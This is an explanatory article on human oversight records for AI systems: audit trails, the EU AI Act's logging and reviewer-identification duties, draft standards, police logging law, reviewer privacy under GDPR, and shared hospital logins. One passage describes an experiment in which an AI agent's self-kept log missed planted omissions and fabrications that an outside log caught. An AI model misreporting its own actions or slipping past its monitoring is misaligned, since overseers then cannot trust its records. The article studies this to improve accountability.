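# Identifying who approved, overrode or ignored an AI system: individual responsibility in oversight records

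## Oversight records and the people they mention

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system and to correct or stop it when necessary. Hospitals use it with software that reads scans, and banks with software that flags suspicious payments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give somebody the job, along with training and a place in its structure. The person with that job is the reviewer.

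Software usually stores some trace of what a reviewer does. An oversight record is a stored entry showing what a person did, or did not do, about an AI system's output or action. After a harmful payment has gone out, or a bleed on a scan has been missed, managers, regulators and courts consult these records. They want to know which person acted or failed to act, and whether that person should be held responsible for the result. These two questions are easily confused.

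### How people oversee a system in use

Under the strictest arrangement, the system waits for a person's approval before each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, works this way by default, asking the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Claude Code is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, often many in a row, towards a goal, so users can receive many requests. Over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Review before each action therefore produces a record with an entry for every step, but the user may have given each approval very little thought.

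A looser arrangement lets the system act while a person watches and can interrupt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which Anthropic found experienced users moving towards this arrangement. They approved fewer individual steps, and the longest sessions ran for more than forty minutes without a stop, but these users interrupted more often when something seemed unusual. Such monitoring works only if the reviewer can notice a problem and act on it, which for Gaube and colleagues includes having permission, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. It also leaves little evidence of what the reviewer did. If the software records only interventions, an hour without entries could equally mean that an attentive reviewer found nothing to correct or that nobody was watching.

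People can also check a decision after it has taken effect. Online platforms moderate posts largely by algorithm, and Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that two EU rules involve "appropriately qualified staff" only after the automated decision. The person named in such a file is the later reviewer, and the original decision may have no person's name attached to it.

Many organisations combine these arrangements. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong AI finding, a clinical safety officer reviews emerging patterns of error, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it handles badly. All four parties could have contributed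 to one missed haemorrhage, but the record of that scan would probably mention only the radiologist. How much oversight an organisation needs depends on the stakes. In its checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where automated decisions put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, affects how anyone should read oversight records. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), a law firm's digest of an earlier EDPS publication, lists among its myths the belief that automation leaves human judgment untouched.

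### Logs and audit trails

A log is a chronological record of a computer system's activity, including who accessed it and which operations it performed in a given period. This definition follows the *audit log* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Software writes the log automatically, line by line. *Audit Trails*, a chapter of an older NIST handbook on computer security, recommends that each line give the time of the event, the user ID, the program or command, and the result.

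The handbook's sample log shows that some user IDs are more useful than others for identifying a person. On 27 January someone restarted a machine as "root", the administrator account, which anyone with the password can use, so the entry identifies only an account. The next morning the machine restarted again under "user1", and a line from 42 seconds earlier shows user1 switching to administrator rights, which gives an investigator a starting point for finding the person.

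People use the term "audit trail" loosely. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, treats it as another name for an audit log, but its definition requires that a reader be able to reconstruct a transaction from start to final result. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft architecture for systems of AI agents, distinguish logs, which are whatever the software outputs, from audit records, which are evidence subject to set rules on retention, access, integrity and accountability. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an audit trail that also covers people's decisions, linking technical events, such as a new model version going live, to the approvals and waivers that permitted them.

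Having logs but no audit trail becomes a problem when something goes wrong. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later call unsuitable. Investigators need to know which version of the model was answering, what settings it used, and who had approved its release. The researchers write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

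Audit trails are often tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to an entry can be detected. This does little to reveal events that were never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which the software running an AI agent kept a cryptographically chained log about itself. The experimenters planted 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

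### What a record of a human decision needs

A record of a human decision needs more detail than an ordinary log line, which was designed for computer events. A later reader needs to know who decided, in what role and with what authority, what the system had proposed, what information the person had available, what they decided, and when. Sharma and Shah treat the decision as evidence in its own right and give a similar list. *ANASSA (2026)*, a design for AI agents that work with spatial data, contains another. The table compares both lists with AU-3, a NIST control on the content of audit records, as worded on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page.

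| Field | AU-3 | Sharma and Shah | *ANASSA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Identity of individuals, subjects or entities | Approver identity | Approver "identity/role" |
| Role and authority | Not listed | Authority | Role only |
| What the system proposed | Not listed | Not listed separately | The version of the plan up for authorisation |
| What the person saw | Not listed | Information presented | Evidence viewed |
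| Decision | Outcome of the event | Decision and any modifications | Decision and optional modification |
| When | Time of the event | Time | Timestamp |

Both newer lists include what the person saw, but the general-purpose control does not. Without that field, nobody can judge afterwards whether the decision was reasonable on the information available. Authority needs its own field because, as Sharma and Shah note, a system may establish beyond doubt who someone is even though that person lacks permission for the action. Conversely, the law firm DLA Piper, commenting on the EDPS checklist, warns that a policy document may keep a person "in the loop" when the real workflow gives them limited time. Because of the slash in *ANASSA*'s "identity/role", a system that stores only a role, such as "duty manager", could arguably satisfy it.

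*Contestable Agents for Data Governance (2026)* proposes a stricter rule, under which the database would require a named reviewer, the versions of the model and its instructions, and a rationale for each intervention. The rationale is the field that most often determines whether an outsider can follow what happened, and it is also the most tedious to write.

Standard tools seldom produce all of this. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that combined the context and logic of a decision with a record of human override. Solozobov is proposing his own format, so he has some interest in finding a gap, but the paper does go through what the leading formats lack. Having the right fields doesn't guarantee a useful record either. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*,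 tested a published template for decision records and found that its automatic check accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank, because it checked only that each section was present.

### Three lines from a bank's log

A hypothetical example illustrates the gaps. A bank uses an AI system that examines outgoing payments and recommends releasing or holding each one. Three analysts, Dana Okoro, Luis Haas and Mei Tan, share one queue of recommendations, and any of them may take the next item. If nobody responds to a request for review within thirty minutes, the bank's software releases the payment. One morning's log includes these lines.

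| Time | Payment | AI recommendation | Event | Recorded under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | P-4471, €18,200 | Release | Approval | d.okoro |
| 09:31:52 | P-4480, €6,950 | Hold | Override: release | l.haas |
| 10:05:00 | P-4493, €41,000 | Hold | Review request from 09:35:00 expired; automatic release | payments-review |

The line for P-4471 is an approval, a recorded act by which a reviewer lets an AI output take effect. It records when Okoro clicked, but not what she did beforehand. She may have studied the customer's payment history, or she may have had only a one-line summary and a button. The log also does not give the limit of her authority, so a reader cannot tell whether she was entitled to release €18,200. Because her decision matches the recommendation, the line would be the same whether she studied the case carefully or approved it by reflex, so a reader could not detect automation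 bias from it.

Entry P-4480 is an override, a recorded act by which a reviewer rejects, changes or reverses what the system proposed. The log has no column for reasons, so Haas might have telephoned the customer, misread the payee's name, or followed a supervisor's spoken instruction. The log also omits the system's grounds for the "hold", so there is no way to tell whether he ever saw them.

The third payment left the bank after an unanswered warning, meaning an alert or request for review to which no one responded before it expired or the harm occurred. Software recorded the warning as unanswered when the timer ran out. Three people could have answered, but the log does not show which of them was on shift, whether the request reached anyone's screen, or whether one of them opened it and left it for a colleague. Sharing a queue may have contributed to the lack of response. When Gaube and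 colleagues applied their documentation template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel or act less responsible when others share the task.

Sharma and Shah count an unavailable human as a failure that policy must handle explicitly, with a timeout, another approver, a safe fallback or termination. This bank has a timeout but no safe fallback, since the money is sent if nobody responds in time.

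### Named, acting, answerable

Readers of such a log can draw three conclusions of increasing strength, and each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

Identification means that the record gives a person's name or unique code, not just a role, team or account. The expired request identifies no one because "payments-review" is a queue. The other two lines each identify a person if the bank can match each user name to one employee.

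Attribution is the justified conclusion that the identified person performed the recorded act or omission. Suppose Okoro left her desk at 09:10 with her session open, and Tan, clearing the backlog from the nearest screen, approved P-4471. The log entry would be the same as if Okoro had approved it, so it would identify her but not justify the conclusion that she gave the approval. Zhao works through a similar constructed case, in which an AI agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window. The entry supports only the conclusion that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. The case also includes an extra email from an account that a person could have used too, and its sender remains unknown until another record establishes who or what sent it.

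More detail in the same log would not close this gap. Brandes defines fidelity as the truth of what a record states about a decision, including whether the named authority really decided. Inspecting the record alone cannot establish fidelity, because a false record of the same form would pass every test that a true one passes. Outside evidence is needed, such as a second record kept by a party the decider does not control. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

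Responsibility means being properly answerable for an outcome, and it requires more than attribution. Suppose the override of P-4480 is correctly attributed to Haas, who was at his desk, remembers the payment and made the decision himself. Suppose also that the system had recommended a hold because the receiving account appeared in an earlier fraud case, but a display fault kept this warning off his screen. The documents he could see were in order, so he released the money, and a fraudster collected it. That alone does not make Haas answerable for the loss, because responsibility also depends on matters such as what he could have known and whether he could have prevented it. Zhao holds that approval records cannot settle the approver's understanding or legal responsibility, even when no record is missing. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight structures that give people the responsibility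 to prevent harm without the agency to do so.

The log can also omit the person most responsible. Somebody at the bank decided that a payment under suspicion should go out if nobody responded within thirty minutes. €41,000 was released at 10:05 because of that decision, and the log doesn't name who made it.

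## What law and standards require the record to say about people

A law can require an organisation to log events, to assign someone to oversee an AI system, or to identify that person in the log. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes all three duties, but in separate articles and on different bodies. The duty to identify the person applies to only one kind of system.

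Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. Under the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products or safety components of products, such as medical devices, and others are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

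These requirements probably would not apply to the bank with the three analysts, because Annex III covers systems that score people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. Annex III does cover tools that rank job applicants, so such a tool is a better test case.

### Logging events and assigning overseers

Article 12, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that they can automatically log events over their lifetime. The relevant events are those that help someone notice a risk or a substantial modification, follow the product after its sale, or monitor its operation. The aim is traceability "of the functioning of a high-risk AI system", which a hiring tool could achieve by recording each ranking, the software version and any errors. A recruiter's override might be a relevant event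 if it helped to reveal a risk, but the general logging duty does not require the entry to identify the recruiter.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 contains no general requirement that the software record who used these powers, so a system that did not log who pressed its stop button would not obviously breach it.

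Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In law, natural persons are human beings as opposed to companies, so a deployer cannot assign oversight only to a department. The paragraph does not prescribe how to document the assignment, and paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff.

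Practitioners often ask for more than the wording of Article 26 requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns small firms that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It advises them to show a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervention and the route for escalation. This is sensible, because a deployer would struggle to convince an inspector that it had chosen competent people if it could not name them.

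It also concerns a different document from the log. A staff list shows who had the job, but only a log entry shows who acted on a particular output, so an investigator may need both. If the bank had kept a rota for its payments queue, the rota could have shown which analysts were on shift when the request about P-4493 expired.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Must a record identify a reviewer? |
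|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1)–(2) | Provider | Build in automatic logging of relevant events | No |
| Article 12(3)(d) | Provider of a remote biometric identification system | Enable the log to identify the people who verify results | Yes |
| Article 14(1)–(4) | Provider | Make effective human oversight possible | No |
| Article 14(5) | Provider and deployer of a remote biometric identification system | Ensure that two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Only through Article 12(3)(d) |
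| Article 19(1) | Provider | Keep automatic logs under its control | No |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people | No |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep automatic logs under its control | No |

For systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, the amended Act on EUR-Lex provides for fines on "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. Reviewing outputs does not by itself make an employee an operator. The AI Office's inspectors may still ask staff for explanations and record their answers, which gives them a way to find out if the log does not show who acted.

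### The one system whose log must identify people

Article 12(3) sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as faces with a reference database. Their logs must be able to record the start and end of each period of use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results.

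The last item applies only to systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, because the opening words of the paragraph limit the whole list to those systems. It is commonly misread as covering every high-risk system, but it doesn't cover even the other biometric systems in point 1, which sort people into categories or infer their emotions. A company that uses a high-risk hiring tool therefore has no duty under Article 12(3)(d) to log which recruiter checked a ranking, and neither does a hospital with a high-risk diagnostic system.

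The identification rule depends on Article 14(5). Before a deployer acts or makes a decision because of a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and suggests that automatic entries in the system's log could be enough to record their separate checks. The rule adds a second person who can be identified in the log, but experiments are needed to determine whether a second reviewer catches more errors.

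Suppose that a stadium operator lawfully compares spectators' faces with a list of banned fans. The system reports a match, two members of staff check it, and a steward turns the spectator away. The minimum log would cover the period of use that evening, the ban list, the image that matched and the identities of the two verifiers. It would not have to include when either check took place, why the verifiers confirmed the match, or even what each of them concluded. Of the fields that Sharma and Shah want in a record of a human decision, the legal minimum includes the person's identity but omits most of the others. Even the recorded identities could be wrong, since one employee could enter both confirmations if the two shared their passwords.

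Article 14(5) lifts the two-person requirement for police work, migration, border control and asylum, but only if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The stadium operator cannot use this exception, but a police force might. That matters because policing is one of the main reasons governments want face recognition.

The wording leaves some doubt about what a police log must then contain. Article 12(3)(d) has no exception of its own, but it refers to verification "as referred to in Article 14(5)". This could mean that a single officer still verifies the match and the log must identify that officer, or that the duty to identify verifiers does not apply when Article 14(5) verification is not required. The first reading fits the purpose of the log better, since removing the second officer is no reason to leave the remaining one anonymous.

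Article 26(10) gives some further protection when police search recordings rather than a live feed. Officers may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output, and they must document each use in the relevant police file. In a targeted search for a suspect, the force must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless it is making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. The authorisation may well show who approved the search, but someone else may later accept the match, and the paragraph does not expressly require the file to name that person.

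### Six months of logs, from December 2027

Providers and deployers must both keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's duty, and Article 26(6) contains the deployer's. The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, may set a different one. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

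The duty covers only logs that are "automatically generated". A recruiter may see the AI system's ranking in one program and enter the rejection in the company's ordinary personnel software. The AI system's log would then contain the ranking, but the recruiter's decision would be recorded only in the personnel software, which the six-month rule may not cover. An employer could therefore delete the oversight record while keeping every log that the Act requires.

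Some harms take more than six months to come to light. An applicant may learn only a year later that a company rejected a whole group of similar candidates. The employer could not justify deleting the records before then merely by citing the six-month minimum, because the Act also requires the retention period to be appropriate to the system's purpose. But the Act does not say how much longer than six months is appropriate for hiring.

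None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, until the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus was signed on 8 July 2026, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The logging and oversight duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products regulated under Annex I. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

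The Act generally applies to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool sold in 2026 and never significantly changed could therefore remain outside these duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The log of an older police face recognition system may not have to identify the people who verify its results until then.

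The amended Act also directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26. The guidelines could specify whether a human override counts as a relevant event and how a deployer should document its assignment of reviewers. They could not extend Article 12(3)(d) to other systems, because that would require a change in the law.

### What the draft standards add

Technical standards turn these broad duties into instructions for engineers. A company may comply in another way, but once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards may therefore shape what logs contain more than the law's articles do.

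ISO/IEC's draft standard on logging, 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for a log entry into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. A reviewer's intervention is therefore one of the events to consider logging, along with software errors and suspected attacks. The draft gives a "user override event" as an example of an event type and approving a transaction as an example of a decision that a log can include, but Article 12 mentions neither.

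The draft is less firm about identity. It lists a source identifier, a label showing which component, system, user or outside observer generated an entry, as something the entry "can" include. In standards, "can" expresses a possibility rather than a requirement, and the label may point to a machine. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's account of the draft, includes user IDs among the information to log, but only "where privacy permits". A company could read this as an instruction to include them unless the law forbids it, or as permission to leave them out whenever privacy seems to be a problem.

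The draft also defines a controller as an authorised human "or another external agent" that exercises control over the system, so an entry stating that "the controller" overrode an output would not show that a person did so. Its terms for taking over, releasing and transferring control are more useful to investigators. If developers logged these handovers with user IDs, a later reader could work out who was in charge at a given minute, even if that person did nothing. The draft requires the technical documentation to specify any interaction with human controllers, where applicable, but that documentation describes the system's design and would not record what happened on a particular day.

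The European companion, prEN 18229-1, is a draft titled *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, one of the European standards bodies. It interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, so that an authority or provider can verify that it worked within its intended purpose. Its examples of changes that can be logged include changes in sensor values, accuracy, security status and data quality. Its clause on "natural persons involved in review" is in the special rules for remote biometric identification, as is the Act's rule on identifying such people. Unless the final text changes, a developer of hiring software could follow the draft closely and find no equivalent clause about recruiters.

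Two features of CEN's draft could help outside biometrics. First, it defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so software could log a missing reply to a warning as an event. Second, where a foreseeable hazard could cause irreversible harm, it requires logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For a missed tumour or a wrongful refusal of a job, that could mean years rather than six months, but keeping logs longer would not identify the people involved if nobody had recorded who they were.

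A third draft, prEN 18229-3, deals with human oversight. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, separates retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It lists clauses on overloaded reviewers, reviewing who holds oversight assignments, testing for automation bias, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The requirements on the independence and competence of "manual reviewers", and a set of documentation requirements, appear again under remote biometric identification. An earlier VDE article shows that oversight and logging were once due to share a single standard. Because they are now in separate documents, a developer has to combine a clause on how a person overrides an output with a clause on what the log keeps.

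All three standards were still drafts at their latest recorded stages. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage, the last before publication, and that prEN 18229-1 had entered public enquiry, when national bodies collect comments. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 projects publication on 30 May 2027. The oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, is further behind. DIN opened it to comments in August 2026 and closed the German enquiry on 7 October. If these timetables hold, developers of Annex III systems would have about six months between publication of the logging standard and the start of their duties, and perhaps less for oversight.

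### Who looked at a police database

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data, requires identification of individuals more broadly than the AI Act does, though for different actions. Article 25 requires logs of at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data in automated systems. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, "as far as possible", the identity of the person who consulted or disclosed the data. These rules apply whether or not the system uses AI. The AI Act leaves the directive in force, so a police force that uses face recognition must follow both.

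The two laws require records of different moments. If an officer opens a suspect's file after a face match, Article 25 calls for a log entry that identifies the officer as the person who consulted the data. If the officer then confirms the match, the confirmation may count as an alteration, which Article 25 requires to be logged without specifically requiring the officer's identity. For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3)(d) of the AI Act requires the log to identify who confirmed the match. That requirement does not cover a system that predicts reoffending, so the police log may show who read the score but not who relied on it.

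Article 25 also limits use of the logs to verifying that processing was lawful, self-monitoring, protecting the integrity and security of data, and criminal proceedings. A supervisory authority can ask to see them. The article sets no minimum retention period. Member states could give some systems that predated the directive until May 2023 to comply, or in exceptional cases until May 2026, so police databases may have little usable history from earlier years.

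The United Kingdom copied these rules into section 62 of its Data Protection Act 2018 and changed them after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement for police logs to show the justification for a consultation or disclosure. Logs must still show the date, the time and, so far as possible, the identity of the person who consulted or disclosed the data. Ministers argued that an officer who misused a database was unlikely to record an honest reason. They expected the wider cut in manual logging to save about 1.5 million hours of police time a year.

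That argument has some merit, because software can capture a user ID and a time automatically, while a reason has to come from a person, and people under pressure type whatever the form accepts. The argument is weaker for errors than for misuse. An officer who consulted the wrong file by mistake has no motive to lie, and a recorded reason could show how the mistake arose. Even a false reason can be useful, because investigators can test it against other evidence. After the change, a British log may still identify the officer correctly, but investigators may have to reconstruct the purpose from case files and interviews.

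### American laws on frontier developers

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not fill this gap because they concern companies that develop the most capable general models. Anyone named under them would be someone at the developer, not the recruiter or police officer who acted on an output.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices. When a developer reports a critical safety incident to the state, the report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report does not have to name the employee who approved or ignored something. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required each developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The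 governor signed it that December under an agreement to bring it closer to California's law. Designating a senior manager identifies who answers for a compliance programme, but it would not identify who made each decision in a log. Illinois's SB 315 likewise regulates the developers of frontier models, not the daily work of reviewers elsewhere.

### The reviewer's own privacy

An organisation can choose to record a reviewer's name even where no law requires it, but in the EU it must then follow data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. This includes a reviewer's name, as well as a code such as "d.okoro" or "reviewer 17" if the organisation can match it to an employee.

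An organisation may still identify people in its records, but it needs a lawful basis for recording a name, should record no more than its purpose requires, and should delete or anonymise the entry when that purpose has ended. A deployer of remote biometric identification will be able to rely on a legal duty once Article 12(3)(d) applies. The deployer of a hiring tool will usually need another justification, such as its legitimate interest in investigating mistakes. That interest seems strong when a decision can keep someone from getting a job. Using the same log to rank recruiters by how many seconds they spend on each file would be harder to defend.

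The draft logging standards accommodate these limits through de-identification, which removes the link between information and the person it concerns. If a company replaces names with codes and keeps the key under separate control, investigators can recover an identity when they have a reason to. Once the company destroys the key, for example after six months, the log may still show that somebody approved an output at 09:14, but not who.

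People affected by a decision may want the reviewer's name as well. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar request in case C-579/21, *Pankki S*, decided on 22 June 2023. The applicant had been an employee and a customer of Pankki S, a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that other employees had consulted his customer data several times in November and December 2013, and he doubted that this was lawful. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had consulted the data, exactly when, and for what purposes.

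The bank explained why its employees had handled the applicant's data but withheld their names, saying these were the employees' personal data. It said that someone with the applicant's surname owed money to a customer he advised, and that it had wanted to know whether he was that debtor and whether he had a conflict of interest. Its internal audit department had obtained a statement from each employee who had handled the data. Finland's data protection authority rejected the applicant's complaint, and a Finnish court then referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

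The Court held that the GDPR's right of access covers the dates and purposes of such consultations. The right does not generally cover the identity of employees who consulted the data under the employer's authority and on its instructions. People are entitled to information about "recipients" of their data, but these employees do not count as recipients. The exception is where the names are essential for the person to exercise their GDPR rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights and freedoms must be taken into account. It made no difference that Pankki S was a regulated bank or that the applicant had worked there.

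*Pankki S* concerned people who looked at data, but its reasoning applies fairly well to people who approve an AI system's output. A rejected job applicant who asks for the name of the recruiter behind the decision would probably have to show why dates and purposes are not enough. The AI Act doesn't clearly help the applicant. Article 26(11) entitles people to know that a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 86 entitles some of them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but neither article mentions the reviewer's name.

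An employer that refuses to give an applicant an employee's name still has reason to record it. The Court observed that an applicant unconvinced by the employer's account can complain to the data protection authority, which can obtain the information it needs from the employer. That remedy works much better if the employer has recorded the name. In *Pankki S*, the bank knew which employees to question.

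The ruling covers only staff who follow their employer's instructions. It would not cover an employee who opened a neighbour's file out of curiosity, and the case for disclosing that employee's name would be stronger. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a reviewer who overrides an AI system against company policy, because the override may breach one instruction while still being part of the job.

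Data protection law also gives reviewers rights over what the log records about them. Okoro could ask the bank for the entries under "d.okoro" and ask it to correct any that are inaccurate. If Tan had approved P-4471 from Okoro's open session, Okoro could contest the entry, provided she found out about it before the bank deleted any evidence of who was at the desk.

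## Linking a log entry to one person

To contest the entry for P-4471, Dana Okoro would have to show where the connection between her and the code "d.okoro" had failed. That connection is made in several steps. At enrolment, the organisation checks who someone is and gives that person an account. At login, the person proves that they own the account, which engineers call authentication, usually with a password, a card or a fingerprint. The software then opens a session and attributes everything typed or clicked at that screen to the account's owner until the session ends. When somebody acts during the session, for instance by approving a payment, the software records the action with the account's code and the time.

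Most software checks identity only at login. The code on a later entry therefore identifies the right person only if whoever logged in is still at the screen. If Mei Tan approved the payment from Okoro's open session, the only failure was in treating an action in that session as Okoro's own. The bank had enrolled Okoro correctly, Okoro had logged in correctly, and the software stored the approval accurately.

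Hospitals are a good place to study these links, because clinicians share computers, move around constantly and work with records that the law protects.

### American rules for health and drug records

In the United States, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must follow the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its technical requirements, set out in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, include assigning every user a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity" and verifying that anyone seeking access is who they claim to be. Each organisation must also have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The rule does not list what each log entry must contain, but the unique name or number would be of little use for tracking users if the log left it out.

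The rule is less strict about sessions. Automatic logoff after a period of inactivity is "addressable", so an organisation may use a reasonable alternative or explain in writing why the measure doesn't suit it. Even a strict timer leaves a session open for some time after the user walks away. Okoro left her desk at 09:10 and the approval came at 09:14:07, so a five-minute timer would not have closed her session in time.

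This text dates from 2003 and was last amended in January 2013. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a major revision in late 2024 and received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the project under "long term actions". The 2013 wording applies until a final rule replaces it.

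The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further for electronic records that its own regulations require, such as a drug company's manufacturing records. Its Part 11 rules, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), require companies to keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of actions that create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier information, so if someone alters a test result from 4.1 to 4.7, an inspector can still find the 4.1. The audit-trail clause mentions the date and time of an operator's actions but not the operator's name. Part 11 links records to people mainly through signatures.

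An electronic signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may ever reuse it. The company must verify that person's identity before issuing the signature. Unless the signature relies on biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. Someone who signs several records in one continuous session must enter all the components the first time, and at least one that only they can use each time after that. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means. The signature must be linked to the record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means.

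Under such a rule, Tan would have needed Okoro's password to approve P-4471, even with the session open. Part 11 also requires that any attempt to use another person's signature take at least two people working together. This stops an impostor acting alone, but a colleague can still sign if the owner has shared the password, because the two of them are working together.

### Borrowed logins and shared screens

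Clinicians lend each other logins often enough to matter when linking a log entry to one person. For *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues asked medical staff between January 2014 and January 2015 whether a colleague had ever given them a login. They asked about receiving logins because they expected people to be less open about giving them away. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) said yes, including all 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 38 of 66 nurses. The 171 people who gave a number had received an average of 4.75 logins each.

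Many people had borrowed a login to do work that the hospital expected of them. Among students, 77% said they needed the system but had no account, compared with 28% of working staff. Others had accounts whose permissions did not cover their duties. The problem began at enrolment, when the hospital put these people to work before giving them suitable access.

The survey cannot show how many log entries carry the wrong name, because respondents reported only whether they had *ever* received someone else's login. A senior doctor who borrowed one as a student counts the same as a nurse who does it weekly. About 2,500 people saw the invitation to the Hebrew-language survey and 300 opened it, so people with an interest in the subject may be overrepresented. Still, if a similar share of all clinicians have borrowed logins, an investigator can't dismiss a doctor's claim that somebody else used theirs.

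Stricter authentication may not help much. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff can leave a smart card for a colleague just as they share a password, and that fingerprint readers may lead people to go back to paper. They suggest giving every user an emergency option that grants full permissions for a single action and alerts a senior physician or security officer. A junior doctor could then act at once under their own name, which would leave a more accurate record than a borrowed login.

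Staff can sometimes use a system without anyone lending them a login. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* (Carboni, Brightwell and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier fieldwork at two small Swedish county hospitals. Staff kept the patient registration system logged on for everyone to use, and somebody had written the password to another system on a consultation room's wall. They protected the medical records more carefully because these held more sensitive information. A user code may therefore be much better evidence of who made an entry in one hospital system than in another.

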